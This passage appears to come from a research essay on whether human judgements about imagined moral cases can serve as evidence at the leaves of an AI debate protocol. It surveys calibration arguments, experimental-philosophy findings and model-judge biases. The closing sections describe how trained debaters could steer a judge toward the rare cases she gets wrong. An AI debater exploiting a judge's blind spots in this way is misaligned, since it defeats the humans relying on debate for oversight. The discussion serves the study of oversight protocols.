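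In *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, McCain and Moretti argue that an experience can no longer justify a belief by itself once you attend to the fact that you are having it. When you see a dog on the trail ahead, you normally just believe that a dog is there. But if you attend to your visual experience of the dog, you are thinking about a representation, which could be inaccurate, and you need a reason to trust it. The experience then loses what they call its "forcefulness", the sense of being shown how things are. This is a particular problem for the judge, because a protocol that asks how the surgeon case strikes her makes her attend to her own reaction in the same way.

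Attention probably doesn't always have this effect. Most people who notice that they are seeing a dog still feel that a dog is there. But even if the feeling remains, someone who has to report her reaction can reasonably ask why it is a guide to the facts.

McCain and Moretti propose that an appearance justifies a belief when the truth of that belief is a necessary part of the best explanation of the appearance. This would also answer Huemer's argument, since appearances could then justify beliefs even if his principle were false. When someone seems to see a dog, the best explanation is usually that a dog is there. In the surgeon case, Bob can explain the intuition without assuming that the operation is wrong. He can say that people have learned that doctors who kill patients do terrible harm, and that they recoil from the killing even in a story that removes the harm. Alice can likewise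 trace Bob's conviction that five deaths are worse than one to the advantages of living among people who care about each other's survival, but neither explanation settles who is right.

### The demand for calibration

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, asks for more than an absence of doubts. Reflective equilibrium is the procedure of adjusting general principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together. Cummins regards it as ordinary scientific method under a new name, with the verdicts serving as observations. But scientists can check their instruments. When Galileo saw mountains on the moon, it was fair to ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the right response was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at objects of known size, shape and colour and seeing how it distorted them.

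Doing the same for intuitions would require an answer key. As Irikefe reconstructs the argument, the key cannot come from intuitions or any other uncalibrated source, and it cannot consist of cases on which everyone already agrees. Cummins thinks only a fully developed theory of the subject could provide such a key, and someone who had that theory would no longer need intuitions. In the surgeon debate, the key would be a list of which killings are wrong. A moral theory good enough to supply that list would already settle whether act utilitarianism is true.

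Suppose 90 out of 100 judges say that operating is wrong. Either 90% or 10% of them are right about this case, depending on whether operating is wrong, but the survey results would be the same either way. Asking another thousand judges would only give a more precise estimate of the share who hold that view. With the eight cards, though, turning over the sixth card shows who misread it.

Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail Cummins's test too. A specialist who checks your vision with a chart relies on her own vision to do it. If a colleague has checked hers, the same question arises about the colleague's. We could check sight against touch or hearing, but Irikefe says that these need calibrating as well. He is right that Cummins's standard is too strict, but agreement between separate senses is stronger evidence than he allows, because there is no obvious reason why their errors should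 coincide.

People who misperceive things also tend to find out, whereas someone who misjudges a Gettier case, according to the philosopher Avner Baz, risks nothing worse than "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus." To show that such judgements are connected to ordinary life, Irikefe cites research by Guy Kahane and colleagues. They found that people who would sacrifice one person to save several in imagined dilemmas were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding an expense account by about $3,000 a year. The correlation was 0.25, so one kind of judgement accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A correlation between two sets of opinions also doesn't show that either is correct.

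Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, offer a more practical standard, which is to test an instrument on part of its range and then use an account of how it works to extend the result to the rest. They see no good way to do this for philosophical intuitions at present but think one may be found. Irikefe believes it is already possible. He would start with everyday judgements, such as whether someone knows something or whether an act is cruel. He thinks people use the same abilities to judge philosophers' cases, so he trusts intuitions about events that could easily happen in the world as it is, subject to correction by experiments. This includes winning a lottery, which is improbable but would take only a few balls falling differently, and excludes a case in which rays from outer space give someone a brain lesion that makes them believe they have a brain lesion.

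Thomson's original story comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Alice's final version is further from meeting it, because many people help to kill a patient and none of them ever talks. She added those details to ensure that act utilitarianism implies that operating is right. The more firmly she establishes that implication, the less reason there is to trust the judge's intuition.

Irikefe's proposal has a more basic difficulty in this debate, because in everyday life the acts that respect people's rights usually also maximise well-being. A judge whose intuitions follow rights and a judge whose intuitions follow well-being could both get a perfect score on a test made of everyday cases and still disagree about the surgeon. The test would give no reason to prefer either judge, because it leaves out the cases where they differ.

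The same difficulty affects a plan described in *Can AI do philosophy?* by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who attributes it to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several highly capable AI systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust the best performers on philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan available, but concedes that the right answers in ethics may depend on having the right intuitions. A good forecasting record would not show that a system has them.

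### Evidence that both sides accept

Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers make a general mistake by treating their evidence as facts about their own minds. Alice risks a mistake of this kind when Bob denies that operating is wrong but admits that it seems wrong to most people. She may rest her case on what he admits, because the judge can check it.

Williamson's *Evidence in Philosophy* (2007) rejects Evidence Neutrality, the principle that a community of inquirers can always, in principle, agree on whether something is evidence. It rejects the principle for other disciplines as well as philosophy. Weatherson explains that some sceptics dispute so much that hardly any common ground remains, and that it would be odd if their refusal to agree deprived everyone else of evidence. Treating psychological facts as the evidence instead also has a problem, since Williamson says that the gap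 between "we are inclined to believe" Gettier's verdict and the verdict itself "is not easily bridged."

Recursive debate creates the same pressure, because a debater benefits from making claims that the other side won't challenge. "Most people find this wrong" is one such claim. But it can refute act utilitarianism only with the further premise that what most people find wrong in such cases is wrong, and Bob will challenge that premise instead.

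Williamson holds instead that the evidence is the fact itself. If the judge knows that Smith lacks knowledge, then that fact is her evidence, even if others dispute it. On his view, what people call intuitions are applications of the ordinary ability to make judgements. Bob therefore can't dismiss claim 2 as "only an intuition", because someone's judging a claim to be true is no reason to doubt it. A reader commenting on the blog post *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011) objected that intuition is a way of arriving at judgements, and that we have reason to think it is unreliable. That objection is fair if someone can support it for the kind of case in question.

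Ichikawa (2015), in *Intuitive Evidence and Experimental Philosophy*, gives a different argument against treating intuitions as evidence. Bullwinkle, a weak chess player, is blindfolded at a game when his blindfold slips and he sees the position of the pieces. White can give checkmate by moving her rook to the edge of the board. Bullwinkle knows the rules but doesn't notice the move, and he has no intuition about it. Ichikawa says that Bullwinkle already has conclusive evidence that White can win but lacks the skill to use it. If he learned to "see" such moves, his intuitions would be a sign of better reasoning, not extra evidence.

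If claim 2 is like this, it matters little whether the judge has the intuition. Alice should show her what she has missed. That would be easy in the chess game, where Alice could go through the black king's possible escapes one at a time. Nobody has such a procedure for the surgeon case, and two judges who know every detail of the story can still disagree. Each may say that her evidence is the fact itself. On Williamson's view, at most one of them is right, but a developer couldn't tell which from their verdicts.

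Facts about people's minds can still be useful evidence. Weatherson suggests that intuitions might support many philosophical conclusions fairly well, even if they are not the only evidence or the best. He accepts that they don't always help. For example, an argument for vegetarianism needs nutrition science, not intuition, to show that people can be healthy without meat. According to Ichikawa, Jessica Brown holds that someone can gain knowledge by starting from the fact that she has an intuition, provided that her intuitions are reliable, and that she doesn't have to prove this first. That may be enough for the judge, but a developer deciding whether to rely on the judge needs to know whether her intuitions are reliable, which brings back the problem of calibration.

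Williamson now puts more weight on how intuitions go wrong. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he says that philosophers judge cases using heuristics, quick methods that usually work but sometimes produce errors. One he mentions combines reasons as if they were weights on a scale, which goes wrong when reasons don't simply add up. Philosophers then complicate their theories to fit the mistaken verdicts, as a statistician might add parameters to a model until it fits the noise in the data. He recommends simpler theories that fit the verdicts less closely. Some commenters on Leiter's *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) saw a tension with Williamson's earlier work, because "data" in the newer sense can be false and "evidence" in the older sense cannot.

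This lets Bob reply that act utilitarianism is a very simple theory and that the surgeon verdict is a bad data point. Williamson does not apply the idea to utilitarianism. Alice can answer that one should not discard data just because it is inconvenient. To decide between them, the judge would have to see how well the theory handles many other cases, but narrowing the debate has left her with one.

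### Whether there is an independent truth to find

All of this depends on what would make claim 2 true. There may be a truth about the surgeon that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks but is hard to find, as there is about the sixth card and the checkmate. Or there may be no truth about right and wrong beyond what people would endorse after reflection. "Operating is wrong" would then be true if the relevant people would judge it wrong once they had thought about it well enough.

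If the truth doesn't depend on how the judge responds, the response is at best evidence of it. Everyone could be mistaken, as nearly everyone might be about the comprehension principle. Further argument could still help, because a debater might find something everyone has overlooked.

If the truth of a claim depends on what the relevant people would think on reflection, and the judge is one of them, her response helps to make the answer correct, but she can still be wrong. Let H(p) be her answer to claim p after ten minutes with the transcript, and H*(p) the answer she would give with as much time and information as she could use. H* is the answer that matters, and H may differ from it because she is tired or has misread the story. Developers could then do some calibration by giving a sample of judges several weeks to think and comparing their final answers with their quick ones. Tests of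 wording and order would also be more informative, since few people would endorse a verdict they knew depended on the order of the questions. The gap that worries Williamson would be narrower, because the truth of claim 2 would be a fact about what people would think.

Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that an AI system would find a truth more easily if it were made up of our attitudes, because what we would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. This seems too optimistic. No experiment can put people through ideal reflection, and someone has to decide what counts as ideal. A month of reading moral philosophy might lead a judge to a different view from a month of working in a hospital.

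Whether an intuition is true may also depend on whose responses count. Suppose 100 people reflect for as long as they like, and 70 conclude that operating is wrong and 30 that it is right. If there is an independent truth, the split doesn't settle what it is. If the truth is whatever the majority would endorse, operating is wrong. If the truth requires unanimity, there is no answer. If each person's own reflection sets the standard for that person, claim 2 is true for 70 of them and false for 30, so a developer can decide the debate by choosing the judge.

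More reflection would not necessarily make the two groups agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, distinguish between one person's judgements becoming stable and different people's judgements coming to agree. They argue that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to achieve both. Someone unsure whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley may eventually make her principles and verdicts consistent, while her neighbour does the same and reaches the opposite view.

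Whether a leaf claim's truth depends on our attitudes may vary from claim to claim. Bentham's Bulldog notes that God's existence does not depend on them, and it is hard to believe that what people would say about Block's nation determines whether it has experiences. Gettier's verdict may depend partly on how competent speakers use the word "know", which would give their responses some authority. Philosophers have long disagreed about the moral cases, and Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody can verify whether moral truth consists in our attitudes. If Alice and Bob argued about that instead, they would probably reach another contested intuition. So whoever designs the protocol has to take a view on whether a claim's truth depends on our attitudes, or find rules that work either way.

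The table lists the check available for each question and what the debaters may conclude if the answer is yes. Question 6 has two rows because its check depends on the kind of truth.

| Leaf question | Available check | What a "yes" licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the case coherent and fully described? | Look for contradictions and for missing details that would change the verdict | There is a definite case to judge |
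| 2. Does the theory imply the disputed result? | Follow the derivation step by step | If operating is wrong, act utilitarianism is false |
| 3. Does this judge have the intuition? | Her own report | Operating seems wrong to her, which on Huemer's principle gives her some justification for believing that it is, unless she has reason for doubt |
| 4. Do most informed people have it? | A survey, once someone has decided who counts as informed | Bob should explain why so many people are mistaken |
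| 5. Does it survive rewording and reordering? | Experiments that vary the wording and the order | The intuition is probably a response to the case and not to its presentation |
| 6. Is operating wrong, if the truth is independent of what anyone thinks? | No accepted check | Act utilitarianism is false if the "yes" is correct, but nobody has measured how often such answers are |
| 6. Is operating wrong, if the truth depends on reflection? | Longer reflection by the people whose responses count | Act utilitarianism is false by those people's standard, if they would still say "yes" after enough reflection |

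## How reliable judgements about imagined cases are

Researchers can't measure how often a judge's verdicts on cases like the surgeon's are correct, because nobody has a list of the correct answers. They can measure other things, such as how often judges agree with each other and whether their verdicts depend on which story they read first. Philosophers call this kind of research experimental philosophy. Part of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*, has the purely negative aim of showing that intuitions vary with people's backgrounds or circumstances, and that philosophers therefore shouldn't rely on them uncritically.

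When judges disagree about a leaf claim, the cause may be noise, which is chance variation in each judge's answer from one occasion to the next. The cause may also be systematic error, a mistake that judges tend to make in the same direction, so asking more judges doesn't remove it. Or the disagreement may be reasonable, with informed people reaching different verdicts even though none of them has misread the case or reasoned badly.

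Suppose 60 out of 100 judges say operating is wrong and 40 say it is right. If the split is pure noise, every judge has a 60% chance of saying "wrong" on any occasion. Asking them all again a month later would still give roughly 60 to 40, but about 48 would have changed their answer (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). If the judges have settled views, hardly anyone would change. Repeating the question therefore shows how much of the disagreement is noise, but not whether one camp is making a systematic error.

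Experimenters look for systematic error by changing something irrelevant, such as the order in which people read the stories. If verdicts shift, at least one version is leading some people to the wrong answer. Even when verdicts stay the same, one side may be mistaken, or both may be reasonable.

### How far philosophers agree

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited, answered between 50 and 100 questions about their views. Several questions were about imagined cases, including the trolley case that Bob used against Alice and the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five people is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

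In Newcomb's problem, you must choose between taking only a closed box and taking both it and an open box that contains a small prize. A very reliable predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The question is which to choose. In the teletransporter case, a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter, and the question is whether you survive.

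| Case | Answers | Other | Chance that two philosophers who chose a side agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Turn it 63%, don't 13% | 23% | 71% |
| Footbridge | Push 22%, don't 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Newcomb's problem | One box 31%, both boxes 39% | 30% | 51% |
| Teletransporter | Survive 35%, die 40% | 25% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the survey's figures. For the teletransporter, two randomly chosen philosophers who took a side would agree about half the time. If the question has a right answer, at most 53% of those who took a side chose it. A developer who picked one of them as a judge would in effect pick the verdict at random, even if the judge felt certain.

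The trolley figures look lower than the general consensus Kauppinen describes, but Kauppinen is talking about whether the bystander *may* turn the trolley, whereas the survey asked what one *ought* to do. Someone who thinks turning it is allowed but not required can't comfortably give either answer. The Gettier case has also produced less agreement than its reputation suggests. Fifty-seven years after Gettier's paper, 24% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question on the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Some of them may reject his verdict, and others may think a better account of justification can accommodate it.

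Some respondents had also taken the survey in 2009. Most of this group's views shifted by less than two percentage points on the survey's measure, and the largest shift was 5.9 points, towards not turning the trolley. This suggests that philosophers' views are mostly settled, but it doesn't rule out noise, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group total. The survey also asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. About 70% said yes and 19% said no, but this result doesn't show which disagreements are rational.

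### Differences between cultures and between people

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a study suggesting that Gettier's verdict might depend on cultural background. They gave stories like Gettier's to students at an American university. Most students with a Western background said that the person in the story doesn't know, while most of those with an East Asian or South Asian background said that the person does. If this were generally true, the outcome of a debate about the definition of knowledge could depend on where the developer recruited the judges.

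Other researchers could not reproduce the difference, and *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) lists four papers that undercut the claim of cultural differences over Gettier cases. One difference from the 2001 study did turn up again, between Americans and Indians judging a zoo visitor who sees a zebra but couldn't tell it from a cleverly painted mule. Edouard Machery and 46 co-authors ran the 23-country study that Irikefe cites, which had 2,230 participants and in which 70% to 90% of people agreed with Gettier. If a debate's last claim is about a Gettier case, the judge's country therefore probably matters little, but even in the countries with the most agreement, about one judge in ten would decide the other way.

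Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, had expected large differences between groups and now argues that there are few. He points out that people even disagree in much the same way everywhere. In a study of free will across many cultures, people read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and said whether anyone in it could act freely. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant difference between world regions. This counts against the idea that people on each side have simply absorbed their local culture's opinion. But it gives a developer no reason to think the judgements are accurate, because about half of the participants must be wrong if there is a right answer.

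In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused Knobe of cherry-picking. He had cited 30 studies in support of his view in an earlier paper, and they replied with a long table of studies that do report differences. One study, with 3,000 participants, compared Chinese and Western people's responses to trolley cases. Another, with 9,337, found that verdicts on sacrificing one person to save several vary with age. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe answered that these studies show surprising similarity even where the differences are statistically significant.

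Both sides can be right, because in large samples even small differences can be statistically significant, such as four percentage points between two groups of 1,500 people. But a small difference can still change the outcome of a debate if judges are closely divided. For example, Saul Kripke invented a case to test theories of names. All John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but in the story a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. Most philosophers say that when John says "Gödel", he is talking about the thief, not Schmidt. Knobe pooled studies of this and similar cases and found that 56% of responses from Western participants matched the philosophers' answer, compared with 45% from Asian participants. He reasonably calls this difference small, but a developer who went by the majority would get opposite verdicts from the two groups.

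Individual traits predict some verdicts too. People who do well on puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong are more likely to agree with Gettier and to give utilitarian answers to trolley cases. People with more empathy are more strongly drawn to the view that the one person should not be sacrificed. Knobe suggests that correlations like these may help show which intuitions to trust. In the surgeon debate, the two traits favour opposite verdicts, so Bob could ask for reflective judges and Alice for empathetic ones, each with a respectable reason.

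### Order, wording and mood

The best-known evidence that irrelevant circumstances affect verdicts came from the Truetemp case. A surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without his knowledge, and it gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, but has no idea why he believes it. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, reported that people were less willing to say that he knows it is 104 degrees if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had just read about a clear case of someone not knowing. They concluded that such intuitions cannot serve as evidence in the way philosophers had assumed.

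The statistical support for this was weak. The usual threshold for significance is a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if order made no difference, a result at least this large would occur less than one time in 20. The main results had p-values of 0.048, 0.043 and 0.054. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and found no significant effect. He and colleagues then ran it with 1,626 people, and the average answers were almost the same whatever people had read first. But the case is confusing, as the original study said. In Knobe's summary of the first three replications, people's ratings are "all over the place", and many chose the middle of the scale. A judge at this leaf would therefore be hard to predict, though not because of the order of the stories.

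Several studies have confirmed an order effect in the trolley case. People are more likely to say that turning the trolley is wrong if they have just read the footbridge case. Reading the trolley case first has much less effect on judgements about the footbridge, and in many studies researchers detected none. The same holds for the case of the transplant surgeon. Reading it first makes people more critical of turning the trolley, but reading the trolley case first doesn't change what they say about the transplant.

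This supports relying on claim 2, but not on the rest of the surgeon tree. When Alice said that killing is worse than letting die, Bob answered with the trolley case, and by then the judge had been thinking about the surgeon for several rounds. She would be more inclined to condemn the bystander than a judge who met the trolley first. Since the order of the stories can't affect whether turning the trolley is wrong, one of the two orders must make judges more likely to answer wrongly, but the experiments can't show which.

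Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann have proposed an explanation for why the order effect is so limited. They think people deciding whether to divert the trolley normally concentrate on the five people this would save. In the footbridge case, killing the man is what saves the five, so readers have to think about his death, and they then think about the death of the man on the side track too. If this explanation is right, there should be no order effect when a bystander saves three people by pushing them clear and the push also kills someone, because that death is also hard to ignore. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested such a case and found no order effect.

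Mood seems to affect moral judgement less than psychologists once thought. A study with 57 participants reported that people judge others more harshly after a disgustingly bitter drink, but a replication with 1,137 found practically no effect. A review of 51 studies of disgust and moral judgement, with 5,102 participants in total, also found an average effect of about zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

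Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, checked the field as a whole. Twenty teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, typically with about twice as many participants. Depending on the measure of success, between 71% and 78% of the results held up, compared with 36% to 47% in a similar project in psychology. The rate depended heavily on what the original experimenters had varied:

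| What varied between groups | Studies | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the story or task | 31 | 90% |
| The circumstances or manner of presentation | 4 | 25% |
| The kind of people who answered | 4 | 25% |

The last two rows contain only eight studies, too few to show that people respond to what is in a story and to little else. Daily Nous's *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* includes the objection that differences between groups tend to be smaller, so the replications were more likely to miss them. It also includes the objection that some of the failures were out of line with other research. In one of the failed studies of group differences, the replicators found a difference where the original experimenters had found none.

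Replicating a result also doesn't show that the intuition behind it is correct. One result that held up is Knobe's own finding about side effects. People tend to say that an executive who, in pursuit of profit, knowingly harms the environment does so intentionally, but that one who knowingly helps it in pursuit of profit doesn't. Philosophers still argue about whether this reflects the meaning of "intentionally" or a bias against the executive who does harm. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives a clearer example of stable intuitions that conflict. Many people feel that a careless act deserves a lot of blame if it causes harm, that it deserves little if it happens not to, and that luck alone can't affect how much blame someone deserves. These three intuitions don't depend on the situation, but at least one of them must be false.

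### Whether experts judge cases better

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. Defenders of the method of cases reply that philosophers are better at judging philosophical cases, and that a physicist would not settle a question about quantum mechanics by polling the public either. This reply is known as the expertise defence. Training could plausibly make a philosopher less likely to add facts that aren't in the story, to confuse "he knows" with "he has good reason to think", or to answer a question about what is permissible as if it were about what is admirable.

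Some evidence supports the claim. Philosophers largely agree about the thief called Gödel while the public is split, and more reflective members of the public are more likely to share the philosophers' verdict on Gettier cases. Knobe describes a study in which professional philosophers' personality and demographic background predicted hardly any of their philosophical views. But that study asked about positions such as moral realism, and someone could hold a well-considered position and still judge individual cases badly.

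Philosophers may agree because they learned the accepted answers as students, rather than because their judgements are reliable. Those who found the answers unconvincing may also have been more likely to leave the subject. In two studies with 1,174 and 947 participants, Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from all other academics. This finding is consistent with philosophers being either "expert or esoteric", in the words of the paper's title. To decide which, we would need an independent way of knowing which characters in the studies' stories have knowledge.

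Order effects allow a fairer test, because experts should be less susceptible to them whatever the right verdict is. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers the trolley and footbridge cases in different orders. Of those who read the trolley case first, 54% rated the two cases the same, a smaller share than in the group that read the footbridge case first. The order also apparently affected whether the philosophers then accepted the doctrine of double effect, the general principle that, roughly, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Of those who had read the trolley case first, 62% accepted it, a larger share than in the other group.

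Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects, though not on every measure. They used cases about acts and omissions, cases about moral luck, and choices between medical programmes that were worded in terms of either lives saved or lives lost but were otherwise identical. Philosophers with doctorates who specialised in ethics were no less affected than other philosophers or people outside philosophy. If anything, they were slightly more affected, but that difference could easily be chance.

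This is strong evidence against one version of the expertise defence, the claim that training protects philosophers from irrelevant influences. Philosophers may still understand complicated cases better, which may matter more for a leaf claim with as many stipulations as Alice's. But a developer who recruited only philosophers would find that they disagree too. In the PhilPapers Survey, about 31% of respondents accept or lean towards consequentialism, the family of theories, including act utilitarianism, that judge acts by their consequences. Many of these respondents would presumably side with Bob.

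### The Counterexample Game

In the studies above, people judged finished cases. In a recursive debate, the debaters produce the cases themselves, and the judge must decide whether they work. The closest experiment to this is in *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), named after a pastime among philosophy students in which one player proposes a definition, another finds a case it gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition.

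Drucker and Mahowald had language models play both parts, starting from simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One copy of a model described a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. With Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, they ran six chains of ten rounds for each concept, for 1,200 rounds in total. They also ran chains of 50 rounds in which models from three companies took turns at random.

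Five people, the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, then rated 60 of the counterexamples, three for each concept, without knowing which round each came from. A counterexample was valid if the definition misclassified the case, either by including something that doesn't belong or by leaving out something that does. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the same items. The human raters judged 32% valid on average, and the model judged 60% valid.

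The raters all agreed on some items. They accepted that a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself refutes the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". They also rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away as a counterexample to a definition of *neighbour* that required "close proximity", replying that two miles can count as close in the country.

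The five raters disagreed about a case in which a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Under the definition they were given, to accuse someone is to say they did something wrong. Three raters thought the case refuted the definition, and one thought the definition handled it correctly. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because it could require either that the act really was wrong or only that the speaker says it was. So some of the disagreement is about what the definition implies rather than whether the mother accuses her child, and debaters could resolve that part by making the definition more precise.

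To measure agreement, Drucker and Mahowald used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of "valid" verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 32% of the items valid. By chance they would both say "valid" on about 10% of items (0.32 × 0.32) and both say "invalid" on about 46% (0.68 × 0.68), which makes 56% agreement. If they actually agree on 68%, kappa is only about 0.26.

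Across the ten pairs of human raters, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. The pair with the lowest kappa agreed on 57% of the items. The raters agreed more often than chance would predict, but a debater who lost with one of them as judge would have a fair chance of winning with another. Each rater judged each item only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise and how much comes from settled differences about what the words mean.

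Kappa between the model and the human raters' majority verdict was 0.42, higher than for any pair of humans. This does not show that the model is an acceptable substitute for a human rater, because kappa does not measure the direction of disagreements. A human rater and the model disagreed 108 times out of a possible 300. In 96 of those cases the model accepted a counterexample that the human rejected, and in the other 12 the human accepted one that the model rejected. Kappa can be fairly high despite this imbalance because raters who accept very different shares of the items would agree less often by chance.

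By these totals, a human rater agreed with the model 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. The model therefore differs from people systematically, and asking it repeatedly would not remove the difference. This doesn't show that the model is wrong, because nobody has independently established which counterexamples are valid. But it is too lenient to stand in for human judges, and training with it would reward debaters for counterexamples that most people reject.

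The written explanations hint at why. The human raters often gave a short verdict, such as "classic!" or "seems totally fine", and expressed more doubt than the model did. The model usually quoted a clause of the definition and explained why that clause failed, and sometimes cited authorities. Four of the five people said that make-believe play without rules is not a game. The model classified it as one, on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists call it a game. A judge who tries hard to find a reason for each objection may accept too many of them.

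Valid counterexamples also became rarer as the definitions were refined. In the chains that used only Claude Opus 4.5, the model rated 69% of the first counterexamples valid, 42% to 50% of the next two, and 17% to 30% from the sixth onwards. In the 50-round chains, the rate fell from 48% to 9% while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The model's accuracy ratings for the definitions stopped improving after the second round. Since people accept fewer counterexamples than the model does, Drucker and Mahowald treat its rates as upper limits on what people would accept.

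A simple definition usually has an obvious flaw, and once someone repairs it, only borderline cases are left. Something similar probably happens in a recursive debate, because claims with an obvious answer give neither side much to dispute. The judge would then receive the hardest cases, and her record on ordinary ones would overstate her reliability at a leaf. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the human ratings come only from the first few rounds. It also had no human players for comparison, and philosophers have improved some definitions over decades of the same exchange.

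### How model judges decide moral cases

The Counterexample Game was mostly about the meanings of words. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on moral cases. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some of the dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, as the surgeon case does. In such cases people tend to prefer doing nothing to acting, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did.

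A judge with this tendency to prefer inaction would say the surgeon must not operate, but perhaps also that the bystander must not turn the trolley. Alice would get the verdict she wants on claim 2, but that verdict would not show that the judge had noticed what is special about killing a patient for his organs. But whether the tendency is an error is itself a moral question. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they would consider some preference for inaction good judgement.

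In the second study, with 474 people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice about the same act. Cheung and colleagues did not find this bias in people. It is harder to defend because a model that answers "no" both to "Is it wrong to operate?" and to "Is it permissible to operate?" has contradicted itself. Developers can therefore look for this error by asking the question both ways, without knowing which answer is right.

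The third study adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit posts, and the models showed both biases there too, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, suggested that fine-tuning is the likely source. If so, the biases may vary widely between companies and model generations, and a developer would need to test the particular model that will act as judge.

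Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models gave different moral verdicts when the answer labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models match human moral judgement do not hold, because the layout of the options had distorted the answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not remove any bias a model may have towards the first option.

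Models can also share people's mistakes. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. Models could easily have picked this up from the human-written text they learn from. If a developer tested a model judge on such cases by comparing its verdicts with a human panel's, the model would pass because it makes the same mistake as the panel. Adding more people to the panel, or other models that had learned from similar text, would not expose the mistake.

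## How the debaters' choice of case affects the verdict

Researchers chose the cases in the experiments described so far, but in a recursive debate the debaters choose them. Alice could have attacked act utilitarianism with any situation in which it implies something people reject, and she picked the surgeon case because she expected the judge to side with her. So even if a developer knew how often a judge is right about imagined cases in general, the judge might not be right equally often about the cases debaters choose.

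### Natural and induced distributions

Irving, writing for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes the natural distribution, which is the questions people normally face, from the induced distribution, which is the leaf claims that reach the judge once training has made the debaters good at debating. In ethics, the first might include whether a friend should have kept a promise, and the second whether a surgeon may cut up a patient when nobody will ever find out. Irving warns that debaters could concentrate on a strange set of questions that is only a tiny part of the natural distribution. A good record on natural questions "doesn't get you to safety" if the judge's mistakes lie in that set.

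A short calculation shows how quickly the assurance runs out. Let μ(x) be how often question x comes up naturally, ν(x) how often it comes up at a leaf, and ε the judge's error rate on natural questions. If no question is more than c times as common at the leaves as it is naturally, her error rate at the leaves is

Σ ν(x) ≤ Σ c·μ(x) = cε,

where both sums run over the questions she gets wrong. If ε is 1% and c is 5, she errs on at most 5% of leaf claims. If c is 100, the limit is 100%, which is no assurance at all. Hardly anyone meets a case like the surgeon's outside philosophy, so c could be much larger than that.

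Similarly, a judge who would misread only one card in a million is almost always right about a card drawn at random, but a debater can still steer her to the one she would misread, as with the sixth card earlier.

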